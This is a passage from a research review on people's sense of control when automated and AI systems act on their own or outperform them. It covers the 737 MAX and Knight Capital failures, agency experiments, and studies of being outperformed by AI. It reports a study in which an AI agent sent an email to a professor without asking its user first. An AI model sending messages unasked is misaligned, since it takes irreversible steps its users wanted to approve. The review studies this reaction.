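The first involves the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than the previous model's and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, which had also worked against the crew at Nagoya. Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading continued, it acted again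 five seconds later.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), compares the pilot response that Boeing assumed with the one that occurred. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, counter it with the ordinary controls and immediately trim away the extra force on the control column. Boeing also assumed that, if the movement was continuous, pilots would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow a memorised procedure, which includes using two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

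Boeing also had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, where it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the faults that might trigger MCAS by mistake, such as a false sensor reading, so the pilots did not get the other warnings such a fault would cause.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the other. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. MCAS began moving the stabiliser only later, after the crew had retracted the flaps. The crew therefore had evidence for at least three problems: a stall, faulty instruments and a faulty stabiliser. The stabiliser also stopped and started again, so its movement did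 not look much like a continuous runaway.

The crew countered the first two movements with the trim switches. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from acting, and then retracted them. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times over the next six minutes. The crew opposed it every time but did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

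A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft on its previous flight. After the stabiliser had moved several times, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain cut power to the stabiliser's motor. He then restored the power, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut the power again. This test gave him good evidence about the cause. The crew completed the flight by trimming manually. Pilots could therefore find the response that Boeing had assumed, but even this crew did not do so at the first movement.

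On 10 March 2019, the angle-of-attack sensors on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 differed by 59 degrees, and the crew faced similar warnings. The captain began to counter MCAS's first nose-down trim movement about three seconds after it ended. After the second, the crew discussed the cutoff switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the aircraft was still out of trim, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the data show two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests trim power was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS acted again and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died.

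Both crews touched the right controls within seconds but had much more trouble working out which of several problems to treat first, a step Boeing's tests had not examined. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the NTSB based this on preliminary accident reports, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions. The findings are therefore much stronger evidence about the gap in Boeing's testing than about what either crew was thinking.

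### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the event in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

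Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones for execution. Knight had updated it for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the signal meant to start the new code started the old function instead. The old function had originally counted completed trades and stopped when the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function, so now it kept sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

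Staff had a chance to notice the error before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees, naming the program and an error described as "Power Peg disabled", after the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, so staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large and growing position in one of the firm's accounts. The account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these trades came from. Their monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy and did not show each account's limit, so staff had to know the limit already to see that the position had passed it. This account's limit was $2 million, but nothing automatically stopped the orders when the position exceeded it.

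The technology team looked for the fault while the program continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old function then handled incoming orders on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

The SEC does not explain their reasoning, but suspecting the new code would have been natural. They had just installed it, and undoing the latest change is often a sensible first step when software malfunctions. In Landman's terms, they may have found a new frame that was plausible but wrong. If so, they correctly connected the trouble with the update but were mistaken about which servers were causing it.

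The program completed four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. It would have made about 6,000 trades in the 4.1 seconds that a surprised pilot took to touch the controls in the stall experiment. Knight ended up with billions of dollars of shares it had not meant to buy or sell, and lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had no procedure for such an incident, and the SEC found that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped the orders even if staff had misjudged the cause, whereas a repair required the right diagnosis. But it would also have interrupted genuine business, since the program normally handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares. Without an agreed rule, someone would have had to decide to interrupt that business within minutes, before anyone knew what was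 wrong.

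## When do people feel they have lost control?

Losing control of a program, as Knight Capital's staff did, is different from feeling that you have lost it. People may feel they have lost control when a machine does exactly what they asked, and may not notice when a machine quietly makes a choice they would have wanted to make themselves. Most of the evidence on this feeling comes from systems that worked correctly, or from descriptions of such systems. Few of the studies recorded what people had expected beforehand, so the evidence about machines that do better than expected is only indirect.

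### How the sense of agency arises

*From action intentions to action effects* sets out the comparator model, an influential explanation of the sense of agency, or the feeling of causing something. In this model, a person who acts on an intention also predicts the result, and the mind continually compares the prediction with what happens. If they match, the result feels like the person's own doing. Someone who presses a light switch and sees the lamp come on hardly notices the feeling of having caused it. But if the lamp comes on a second before they touch the switch, they notice at once that something else turned it on.

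Because the comparison is between the predicted and actual results, a pleasant surprise could weaken the sense of agency as well as an unpleasant one, as when the manager's agent wrote a better apology than expected. However, Le, Burke and Bayliss, in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, cite earlier research in which people felt more agency over predictable good outcomes than over predictable bad ones. When a machine does unexpectedly well, the surprise might therefore weaken the sense of agency while the good outcome strengthens it.

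Besides prediction, people use what they know about the situation to work out who caused something. *Exploring implicit and explicit aspects of sense of agency* describes a theory by Synofzik and colleagues that separates a feeling of agency from a judgement of agency. The feeling is automatic and draws on bodily movement and sensory feedback, while the judgement is a conscious belief about who was responsible, based on context and other beliefs. The manager could judge that they were responsible for the reply because they set up the agent, without feeling that they had sent it.

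Researchers measure the judgement by asking people to rate how much control they had. The feeling is harder to measure, and the usual method relies on an illusion about time. *How aging shapes our sense of agency* explains that people perceive the delay between a voluntary movement and its result as shorter than it was. Psychologists call this intentional or temporal binding. In a typical test, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. Researchers take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

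Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whose mind is it anyway?* that researchers usually apply both measures at fixed moments, such as after a task, and so can miss rapid changes during it. That would be a problem with an agent that takes twenty steps in a minute, because a user might feel in control during all but one of them.

### What more automation does to the feeling

In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) applied the interval measure, previously used with simple key presses, to an aircraft supervision task. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* reports that when an alarm warned of a conflict with another aircraft, the participant chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. The system then showed whether the manoeuvre had succeeded, and the participant estimated the time between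 pressing the button and seeing this feedback. The researchers compared four levels of automation, which differed in how much of the deciding, entering and executing the system did.

Participants estimated longer intervals as automation increased, which suggests a weaker sense of agency. These estimates were also related to participants' explicit judgements of their agency. The automation in this task worked as designed, so people can apparently lose some of the feeling of control even when nothing goes wrong.

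In a recent set of experiments with similar results, reported in *Swarm UIs*, Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues (2026) studied interfaces made of many small moving modules, with nine levels of assistance. More assistance reduced users' sense of agency, and the difficulty of the task made no difference to this, even though people might be expected to welcome help with a hard task as support for their own efforts.

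Some researchers have proposed this loss as one cause of the out-of-the-loop problem, according to *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*. This is plausible, since people who don't feel they are causing events have less reason to follow them closely. But automation also takes away information, which could cause the same problem regardless of how they feel.

### When the two measures disagree

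In the aircraft task, the interval measure and the explicit judgements roughly matched. Le and colleagues found a case where the two measures moved in opposite directions. In two online experiments, participants watched a circle grow and pressed the space bar to stop it. They lost fewer points the later they stopped it, but lost the most if it turned red first. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes with "Bobby", an artificial partner who could also stop the circle. Bobby was really a simple program that acted on 30% of trials, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size.

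A tone sounded when someone stopped the circle, and the circle changed colour shortly afterwards. Participants held down the space bar to reproduce that delay, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The researchers analysed only the trials on which the participant had acted.

| | Rated control: alone | Rated control: with Bobby | Reproduced delay, as % of the true one: alone | Reproduced delay, as % of the true one: with Bobby |
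|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (123 people) | 68.7 | 63.5 | 98 | 91 |
| Second experiment (102 people) | 71.6 | 62.0 | 89 | 84 |

People said they had less control with Bobby, but their shorter delays implied a stronger sense of agency. In one condition of the second experiment, Bobby watched but could not act. Control ratings in that condition stayed close to those for working alone, so Bobby's power to intervene lowered the ratings, rather than the mere presence of an audience.

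The evidence for the change in delays is much weaker than the evidence for the change in ratings. After both experiments, the data were about three times as likely if Bobby shortened the delays as if he did not. For the ratings, the ratio was more than a thousand. When Bobby only watched, the delays were between those in the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either.

Le and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect how people consciously divide responsibility when someone else could also act. The delays would then reflect the link between a person's own action and its effect, which may be stronger when the person chose to act rather than leave the job to Bobby. Other experiments, however, have found similar shortening when one event causes another without anyone intending it, and some researchers conclude that the measure tracks perceived causes more than agency.

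This would help explain why the two studies differ. The aircraft automation took over steps between the participant's action and the result, which could weaken both the participant's sense of having caused the result and their judgement of control. Bobby didn't make the participant's key press any less effective, but might have pressed first. If this explanation is right, researchers who want to know whether users feel in control of an AI agent shouldn't rely on the interval measure alone.

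A fall in the ratings can be accurate. In the first experiment, participants stopped the circle on 82% of trials when alone and 68% with Bobby, so their lower ratings with him may partly reflect that they determined fewer of the outcomes.

### An email sent without a preview

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied a situation much closer to the manager's complaint email than these laboratory tasks are. They asked 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. None of the students had used it or anything comparable. The tasks used mock documents and a test email account.

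The agent had to find a tuition deadline in a folder, write and send an email to a professor, recommend one of three internships, plan a two-day schedule, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows the averages for three of these ratings.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
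| Finding the deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending the email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommending an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning the schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking the submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted to approve the agent's action significantly more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with any other task except the schedule. In their written comments, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One thought the agent had done a good job with the information it had, but still considered it risky to let it send the email unchecked.

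Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret. The user understands what the agent did and accepts that it acted competently, but regrets that it did so without explicit permission. Better explanations or more accurate output would not remove this regret, because the user objects to the agent taking the final step. A milder version appeared in the schedule task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file as well as answering them. One complained that the agent had not mentioned saving it.

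The idea fits the manager's case well, but the study can't show how common the reaction is or exactly what causes it. The email also received the lowest rating for success, so trust may have dropped partly because of its quality. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. Fifteen of the 20 had said before they started that they were worried about security and unintended actions, which may have made them quicker to object.

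The tasks also differed in several ways. The researchers had labelled the submission check as high-stakes and irreversible, yet people showed no special wish to approve the agent's work on it. But the agent only identified a file, and the student could look at it before handing anything in. In the email task, the agent acted rather than advised, and its message reached another person and could not be recalled. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these differences, and claim only that high stakes are not enough to produce the reaction.

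Every student used a version of the agent that sends without a preview, so there was no comparison group to test whether a preview would have prevented the regret. None of the seven ratings directly measured regret or the feeling of control. A person who wants an agent to ask first next time may have felt a loss of control, or may just be cautious.

Eighteen of the 20 students considered the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot and 14 considered it more capable, but none ruled out using it after the experience.

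### What people will give up for better results

If people value control for its own sake, they should be willing to accept worse results to keep it. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) tested this in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, with three experiments of a little over 200 people each. Participants chose between a human expert and an algorithm. Either one might give advice and leave the decision to the participant, or decide automatically, and either might promise better or worse results.

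In the first experiment, participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income at an expected return of 3% or 21%. The algorithm's promised return accounted for about 26% of the variation in people's preferences, and whether it left them the final decision accounted for about 1%. For the human expert, the figures were 20% and 2%. In the second experiment, participants had a real pound to invest, and control no longer had a significant effect.

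The third experiment replaced investments with dating, and returns with the accuracy of a match, either 75% or 95%. Here control mattered more than accuracy. It accounted for 15% of the variation when the algorithm offered it and 13% when the expert did, compared with 10% and 8% for accuracy. People may well care more about choosing a partner than choosing a share. But a sevenfold increase in profit is also more tempting than a rise in accuracy from 75% to 95%, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of switching from investing to dating. The real investment was also only one pound, and the better option promised only 18 pence more, so people had little to lose by handing over the decision.

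Participants disliked losing the final decision to a human expert about as much as losing it to an algorithm. At least some apparent unease about machines may therefore be unease about letting anyone else decide. But the experiments measured which arrangement people preferred, and someone who gladly takes the higher return may still feel less in control afterwards.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, found that using AI in public services can raise both trust in government and the sense of losing control. They analysed responses from 1,198 people in Britain, who each read three scenarios about tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. In some scenarios officials did the work, and in others AI did routine parts of it with clear benefits. The beneficial AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised the sense of losing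 control from 4.14 to about 4.50 on a seven-point scale.

When the scenarios added a drawback, such as decisions that nobody could properly challenge or a government that could no longer manage without the AI, respondents' sense of lost control rose to about 5.4 and their trust fell below the level for human officials. Wuttke and colleagues describe a possible "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency hide a loss of control that the public notices only later. Their respondents read hypothetical scenarios on a single occasion, so the experiment shows how people react to learning about the drawbacks but not whether opinion would change this way over time.

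The meaning of the result also depends on the survey questions. One of the two trust items was whether government makes "quick and good decisions", and a description of efficient AI is directly relevant to that. The control items were whether "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" and whether anonymous forces make the decisions that affect one's life. These concern a citizen's influence over the state, which differs greatly from a manager's influence over an email, although a newspaper might report both as people losing control to AI.

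### Users who feel more capable

The evidence so far suggests that people feel less in control as machines do more, but Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. They studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day. Participants kept video diaries of their experiences, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes or offices.

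The most common experience among participants was a stronger sense of agency. A father in Singapore had used a chatbot to learn about support for his autistic son. He could now judge whether clinicians were any good, and he no longer felt out of control. A business owner in America was relying on a chatbot for a presentation, but it failed to deliver one ten hours before she met investors. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, because the failure mattered less to her than everything else it had helped her do.

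People with unpredictable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains. But one woman who doubted her own abilities got stuck revising emails with a chatbot and then berated herself for wasting time.

Beacock and colleagues argue that ordinary theories of trust cannot explain why people keep using a system they know to be unreliable. One medical student told them that a chatbot could not break his trust because he had never trusted it. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance already allows for people to rely on a system they do not trust. Beacock and colleagues' more original finding is that users seem to judge the chatbot by how capable it makes them feel.

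This evidence has its own weaknesses. Google funded the research and employed several of the researchers. The researchers recruited daily users, so anyone who had given up chatbots because they felt they had lost control would not have taken part. Beacock and colleagues recognise that reports of greater capability may also be mistaken. *AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reviews research in which AI increased people's self-reported capacity to act, but two researchers worked on both papers, so its support is not fully independent.

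Much of the conflict with the other studies comes from the meaning of "agency". Beacock and colleagues use it for a person's general capacity to shape the world, which they distinguish from direct control over an action and its results. A manager who can now answer two hundred complaints a day has gained capacity, even if they have less say over the wording of each reply. The participants also rarely felt more able to influence institutions. One German participant felt powerless to stop what AI would do to society, which is similar to what the British survey found.

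### Does choosing to delegate make the difference?

Another possible explanation is that people feel in control when they choose to hand over a task, and lose that feeling when someone else makes the choice. The chatbot users had chosen their tools, whereas the British respondents read about a government that had chosen for them. Pochampally and colleagues cite work by Adam and colleagues in which people reported feeling more in control and more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes experiments in which people had a stronger sense of agency when they had more options, and a weaker one when someone coerced them.

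But in the experiments on coercion, the people giving the orders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted themselves. Giving a command freely does not seem to make its result feel like one's own action. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) similarly reports that people had no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they gave to a computer.

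The OpenClaw study also counts against the explanation. The same students gave all five tasks to the same agent, but strongly wanted it to ask first in only one of them. The researchers had assigned the tasks, which limited the students' choice, but to the same degree each time. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it, in case he or she wanted to add or remove something.

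That student had chosen the goal but had not seen the message that would achieve it. The comparator model may explain why this matters. Someone who types "email the professor" can predict that an email will go out but can predict very little of its content, so most of the result has no prediction to match. The chatbot users mostly did not face this problem because, in early 2025, they were largely using systems that produced text and left the user to act on it. They chose to delegate and usually took the final step themselves.

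Whether people kept the final step therefore explains the difference between the chatbot users and the students at least as well as whether they chose to delegate. To separate these explanations, researchers could let half the participants choose whether to use an agent and assign one to the rest, then show half of each group the email before it is sent. All the emails would have to be equally good, and participants would need to answer separate questions about how capable they felt, how much control they felt they had, and whether they regretted delegating.

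## How does being outperformed affect confidence, emotion and effort?

If the manager's agent writes a better apology than the manager could, then waits for approval, the manager has lost no control but may still begin to doubt their own writing. They might try harder with the next complaint or stop trying. They might also feel uneasy about what such machines will do next, or be delighted.

In most experiments on these reactions, researchers tell people that a machine outperformed them, which does not necessarily mean that it did better than they expected. Someone who plays chess against a computer usually expects to lose, so they learn little about the computer or themselves from losing.

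### Losing to a supposed AI

In the conference paper *Outperformed by AI*, Schaap, van de Sande and Schraffenberger (2024) studied people who played a visual reasoning game against a supposed AI. The paper concludes, in its subtitle, that interacting with superhuman AI "changes the way we perceive ourselves". *Being Human in the Age of Superhuman AI*, a summary by the AI consulting company OwnYourAI, gives more detailed results from a later experiment of the same kind.

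Participants in the later experiment solved visual puzzles against the supposed AI. The researchers then showed them a win or a loss with invented completion times, so the winners weren't simply the better players. Participants then rated their sense of agency, their confidence in their abilities and their anxiety about AI.

| Average rating | Told they had won | Told they had lost | Statistically significant difference? |
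|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 5.00 | 4.06 | Yes |
| Confidence at this kind of task | 3.63 | 3.30 | Yes |
| Confidence in general | 3.73 | 3.80 | No |
| Anxiety about AI | 2.34 | 2.40 | No |

Winners reported more agency than losers, by 0.59 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary between people). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen winner would report more agency than a randomly chosen loser about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the result made no difference. OwnYourAI also presents the gap as a 19% reduction in agency, but percentages mean little on a rating scale because they depend on the number at which the scale starts.

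People who lost the puzzle race became less confident in their ability at this kind of puzzle, but no less confident in their ability to cope with life. That is a reasonable response to losing, although in this case the evidence was fake.

The agency result is harder to interpret. The experiment treated sense of agency as the perceived ability to control one's actions and so achieve what one wants, which is closer to perceived control than to the feeling of having caused something. People who have just lost did not achieve what they wanted, so they may give lower ratings for that reason alone. Such ratings can also change differently from other measures of agency, as Le and colleagues found with their artificial partner.

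OwnYourAI found that losing did not directly make people more anxious about AI. It reports an indirect effect, in which losing lowered people's agency and task confidence, and people with lower agency and confidence were more anxious. However, the researchers controlled who lost but did not control how confident people felt, so the link may exist because people who were already nervous about AI come away from any contest feeling less capable. Overall, losers were only 0.06 points more anxious than winners, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

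The summary doesn't name the authors or give the number of participants, which makes these figures hard to check. It also doesn't mention a group that played without hearing a result, so some of the gap may come from winners feeling better rather than losers feeling worse. OwnYourAI mentions potential long-term psychological harm, but participants gave their ratings right after a short game, so the ratings don't show whether losers still felt less capable the next day.

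### Would losing to a person be any different?

Nobody in that experiment played against a human, and failing at a task can lower confidence whoever the opponent is. To find out whether machines have a special effect, researchers would need to compare the confidence gap between winners and losers who faced an AI with the gap between those who faced a person.

Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025) used this kind of design in *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People's Willingness to Collaborate*, but they studied attitudes to the opponent rather than self-confidence. According to *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), an article by one of the researchers for the Berlin research institute HIIG, the 797 participants imagined that they had just finished a poker tournament. They read that a human or an AI opponent had done as well as they had or better, and then said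 how willing they would be to work with that opponent on an unrelated task.

Participants trusted the AI less and were less willing to work with it when it had outperformed them. They doubted its goodwill, its integrity and even its competence, although they had just read that it played better than they did.

HIIG explains this by social comparison. People who are outperformed may feel envy or self-doubt, and protect their self-esteem by withdrawing from whoever beat them. This is plausible, but the reported results concern trust and willingness to collaborate, so the role of emotions is an interpretation. Poker may also have affected the answers. Good players bluff, so people might reasonably doubt the integrity of an opponent that bluffs better than they do. Bluffing would not explain the doubts about competence, though, which fit social comparison better.

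The experiment gives little reason to think that people resent a machine that beats them more than a person who does. Participants preferred to work with an AI rather than a human, whether their opponent had outperformed them or done equally well.

A comparison with AI can also make people more confident. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence*, Reich and Teeny showed people jokes, stories and visual art that participants believed came from either generative AI or a human peer. Those who believed the work came from AI became more confident in their own creative abilities, which could make them more willing to try the activity themselves. Reich and Teeny think this happens because people regard AI as a lower standard of comparison in creative work, and they warn that the extra confidence may not be justified.

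In the puzzle game, by contrast, the researchers told people directly that the machine had won. Creative work has no finishing times to compare, so people can keep believing they would have done better. If the manager thinks machines cannot write with feeling, even an excellent apology from the agent might be encouraging. That belief would be harder to keep if a client read both versions and preferred the agent's.

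### When the better performer is a helper

People may work with an AI that outperforms them instead of competing with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), participants used AI to answer logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, the American law school entrance exam. The AI improved their scores, but they overestimated how well they had done. According to PsyPost's article on the research, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, they thought they had answered about 17 of 20 questions correctly, but the true figure was about 13.

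The researchers repeated the experiment with 452 people, some of whom worked without AI. This time they offered a bonus to anyone whose estimate matched their actual score, in case people had not bothered to think about their estimates. The bonus did not correct the overestimation.

Weaker performers usually overestimate themselves more than stronger performers do, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. This pattern appeared in a large earlier sample of people who had worked without AI. It disappeared among people who used AI, and the stronger performers in that group were no more accurate about their own scores than the weaker ones.

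The same AI skill might therefore lower the confidence of people who compete with it and raise the confidence of people who use it. The studies cannot prove this, because they used different tasks and asked different questions. People in the puzzle game rated their own ability, whereas people in the law-school test estimated a score achieved with AI help. Someone who expects to get 17 questions right with that help may still expect to do badly alone. To compare the two situations properly, researchers would have to ask both groups how well they would do on the next set of questions without AI.

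The manager might accurately judge that they and the agent together answer complaints very well. But they would be wrong to treat the quality of the replies as evidence of their own skill, and they might discover this on a day when the agent isn't working.

### Does losing make people try harder?

People who lose confidence do not necessarily make less effort. In *Human vs. machine*, Spatola and Normand (2020) led participants to believe that an artificial agent had done better or worse than they had, then measured their subsequent performance. One study used a test of cognitive inhibition, the ability to suppress a distracting or automatic response, and the other used an intelligence test. Participants who thought the agent had beaten them performed better afterwards, provided they did not feel uncomfortable with the agent or threatened by it.

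*Machine vs human IQ test*, a popular account from Such Science, describes the intelligence study. About 75 students solved Raven's matrices, puzzles in which a person picks the shape that completes a pattern. The agent they competed against was really a video of a pulsating blob in the corner of the screen. After 24 puzzles, the researchers told some students that the agent had scored higher than they had and others that it had scored lower. They told a third group nothing about scores. Everyone then solved a second set.

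The students who thought they were losing did not get more answers right in the second set, but they reached the right answers faster. The researchers could also compare them with the third group, which heard no result. Speed measures behaviour, so it is more useful than a rating of motivation, but it is only indirect evidence of effort, since people may also work faster because they are annoyed or want to finish.

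With about 25 students in each group, a study can reliably detect only large differences, roughly 0.8 standard deviations in a simple comparison of two groups. The exception for people who felt threatened is even less certain because, according to Such Science, students filled in the questionnaires on self-esteem and attitudes to robots after the second set of puzzles. Struggling with those puzzles might have made some students feel threatened, rather than the other way around.

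Students who felt threatened were also more likely to believe that such systems can improve and would therefore beat them by more next time. An opponent who is slightly ahead gives people something to aim for, but they have less reason to chase one who keeps getting further ahead. If this explanation is right, people may find AI systems more discouraging when they expect each version to be much better than the last. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because it did not vary the students' beliefs about improvement.

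The students also had to keep solving the puzzles themselves, whereas the manager can leave all the apologies to a machine that writes them better. People may therefore put in more effort in an experiment that makes them continue than in a workplace where they can delegate. Researchers could measure effort in conditions more like the manager's by letting people choose between doing the next task and handing it to the machine.

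Professional Go provides some evidence over a much longer period. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) reports that players made significantly better decisions after AI surpassed them, although they could also learn from the AI's moves.

### Threats to safety and to human uniqueness

A person can solve puzzles faster after a defeat and still dislike what the defeat implies. Psychologists who study hostility between groups distinguish realistic threats, such as those to safety, jobs and resources, from symbolic threats to values and identity. A robot that might injure people or take their jobs is a realistic threat, while one that writes moving poetry can be a symbolic threat because it challenges the belief that only people can do such things.

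According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026), Złotowski and colleagues (2017) found that describing robots as autonomous made people feel a greater threat to human identity and uniqueness, and to safety and resources. The description also made their attitudes to robots in general more negative and increased their support for halting robotics research.

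Stein and colleagues (2019) propose a model in which concerns about human uniqueness and about control of the immediate situation predict aversion to intelligent technology. Even a harmless machine can therefore make people uneasy if they doubt they could stop it. In the manager's case, an agent that writes brilliant emails but waits to be told to send them mainly raises the concern about uniqueness, while a mediocre agent that sends its emails unasked mainly raises the one about control.

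Pauketat and colleagues studied which qualities of an AI people find threatening. Across four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and looks up information. The researchers varied whether Corion was described as autonomous, meaning that it governed itself, and whether it was described as sentient, meaning that it could sense and feel. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be to people and how strongly they supported bans on advanced AI.

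The table shows the effects on perceived harm in standard deviations. The figures for the last two experiments are approximate conversions from the published statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | Not significant |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | Not significant |

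Autonomy increased perceived harm in every experiment that varied it. Sentience did so in only one experiment out of three, where its effect was about as large as autonomy's in the previous experiment. One explanation is that people who read only that Corion had feelings assumed it also had a will of its own, and their ratings of its autonomy did rise sharply. In the later experiments, participants were told both whether Corion had feelings and whether it was autonomous, and sentience by itself had no significant effect on perceived harm.

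The effects of autonomy were consistent but small. In the first experiment, the description raised Corion's average autonomy rating from 12 to 75 out of 100, but raised perceived harm by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect was weakest in the largest experiment, where no two of the four versions of Corion differed significantly in how harmful they made AI seem.

In the example of autonomy that participants read, Corion switches itself on when a cool breeze enters the room, abandons its calculations and reads about wind and heat instead. Participants may have been reacting to this neglect of its work as much as to its independence. An AI that worked all night on exactly what its user had asked for might be equally autonomous in some respects and much less threatening, but Pauketat and colleagues did not test one.

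Readers of the autonomous version saw AI as more harmful, but they were also more inclined to say that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment. In the first experiment, the change in views about respect and fair treatment was larger than the change in perceived harm. The autonomous version did not increase support for bans in any experiment, even though people who considered AI more harmful generally supported bans more. Reading about one autonomous assistant may make someone slightly more uneasy about AI without changing their view of what governments should do.

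In all of these results, people were rating a fictional character within minutes of reading about it. The harm questions combine realistic and symbolic threats, so the results cannot show whether people feared for their safety or for their place in the world.

### What people count as human

People who feel that a machine threatens human uniqueness can respond by changing their idea of what makes humans unique. Santoro and Monin (2023) examined this in five studies with 5,111 participants. After learning about advances in AI, people rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human, which the researchers call the AI effect.

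As machines acquire abilities that people once considered special, people attach more importance to the abilities that machines still lack, perhaps to protect human identity. If so, people will have to keep redefining humanity as AI improves, and they may find later changes harder to accept than earlier ones.

Another possible, less emotional explanation is that reading about AI changes what people compare humans with, and so which attributes seem worth mentioning. Similarly, someone who has just read about bats may say that feathers are essential to being a bird, because wings no longer set birds apart, even if they don't feel that bats threaten birds. Ratings of importance alone are not enough to distinguish this explanation from self-protection. It would help to know whether the people who felt most threatened also changed their ratings the most.

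The change could have practical effects if it lasted. A manager who decides that judgement and kindness matter more than elegant prose might spend less time polishing replies and more time calling clients. But these studies measured what people said, and people can rate kindness as essential to humanity without being kinder at work.

### Awe

AI abilities that threaten some people's sense of being special inspire awe in others. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully and colleagues (2025) found that people who know less about AI are generally more open to using it. They are also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities. Their greater openness did not come from thinking AI was more capable or more ethical.

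The type of task matters, as this explanation predicts. Writing a poem seems to require a human mind, so a machine that writes one looks magical to someone who doesn't know how it works. Someone who knows it learned from a vast amount of human writing may admire the poem but find it less mysterious. Sorting numbers doesn't seem to require any special human quality, so people who know little about AI have less reason to be amazed when a machine does it.

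This complicates the idea that people reject machines that take on tasks seen as human. A poem by an AI may threaten a poet's identity but delight a reader who has never tried to write one. Tully and colleagues mostly studied people as potential users, whereas the experiments on puzzles and poker had people compete against a machine. People have less reason to resent an AI's skill when it gives them a useful service than when they have just lost to it.

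Awe can also lead people to overtrust a system, if they adopt it before they know its limits.

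## Does better-than-expected performance raise trust?

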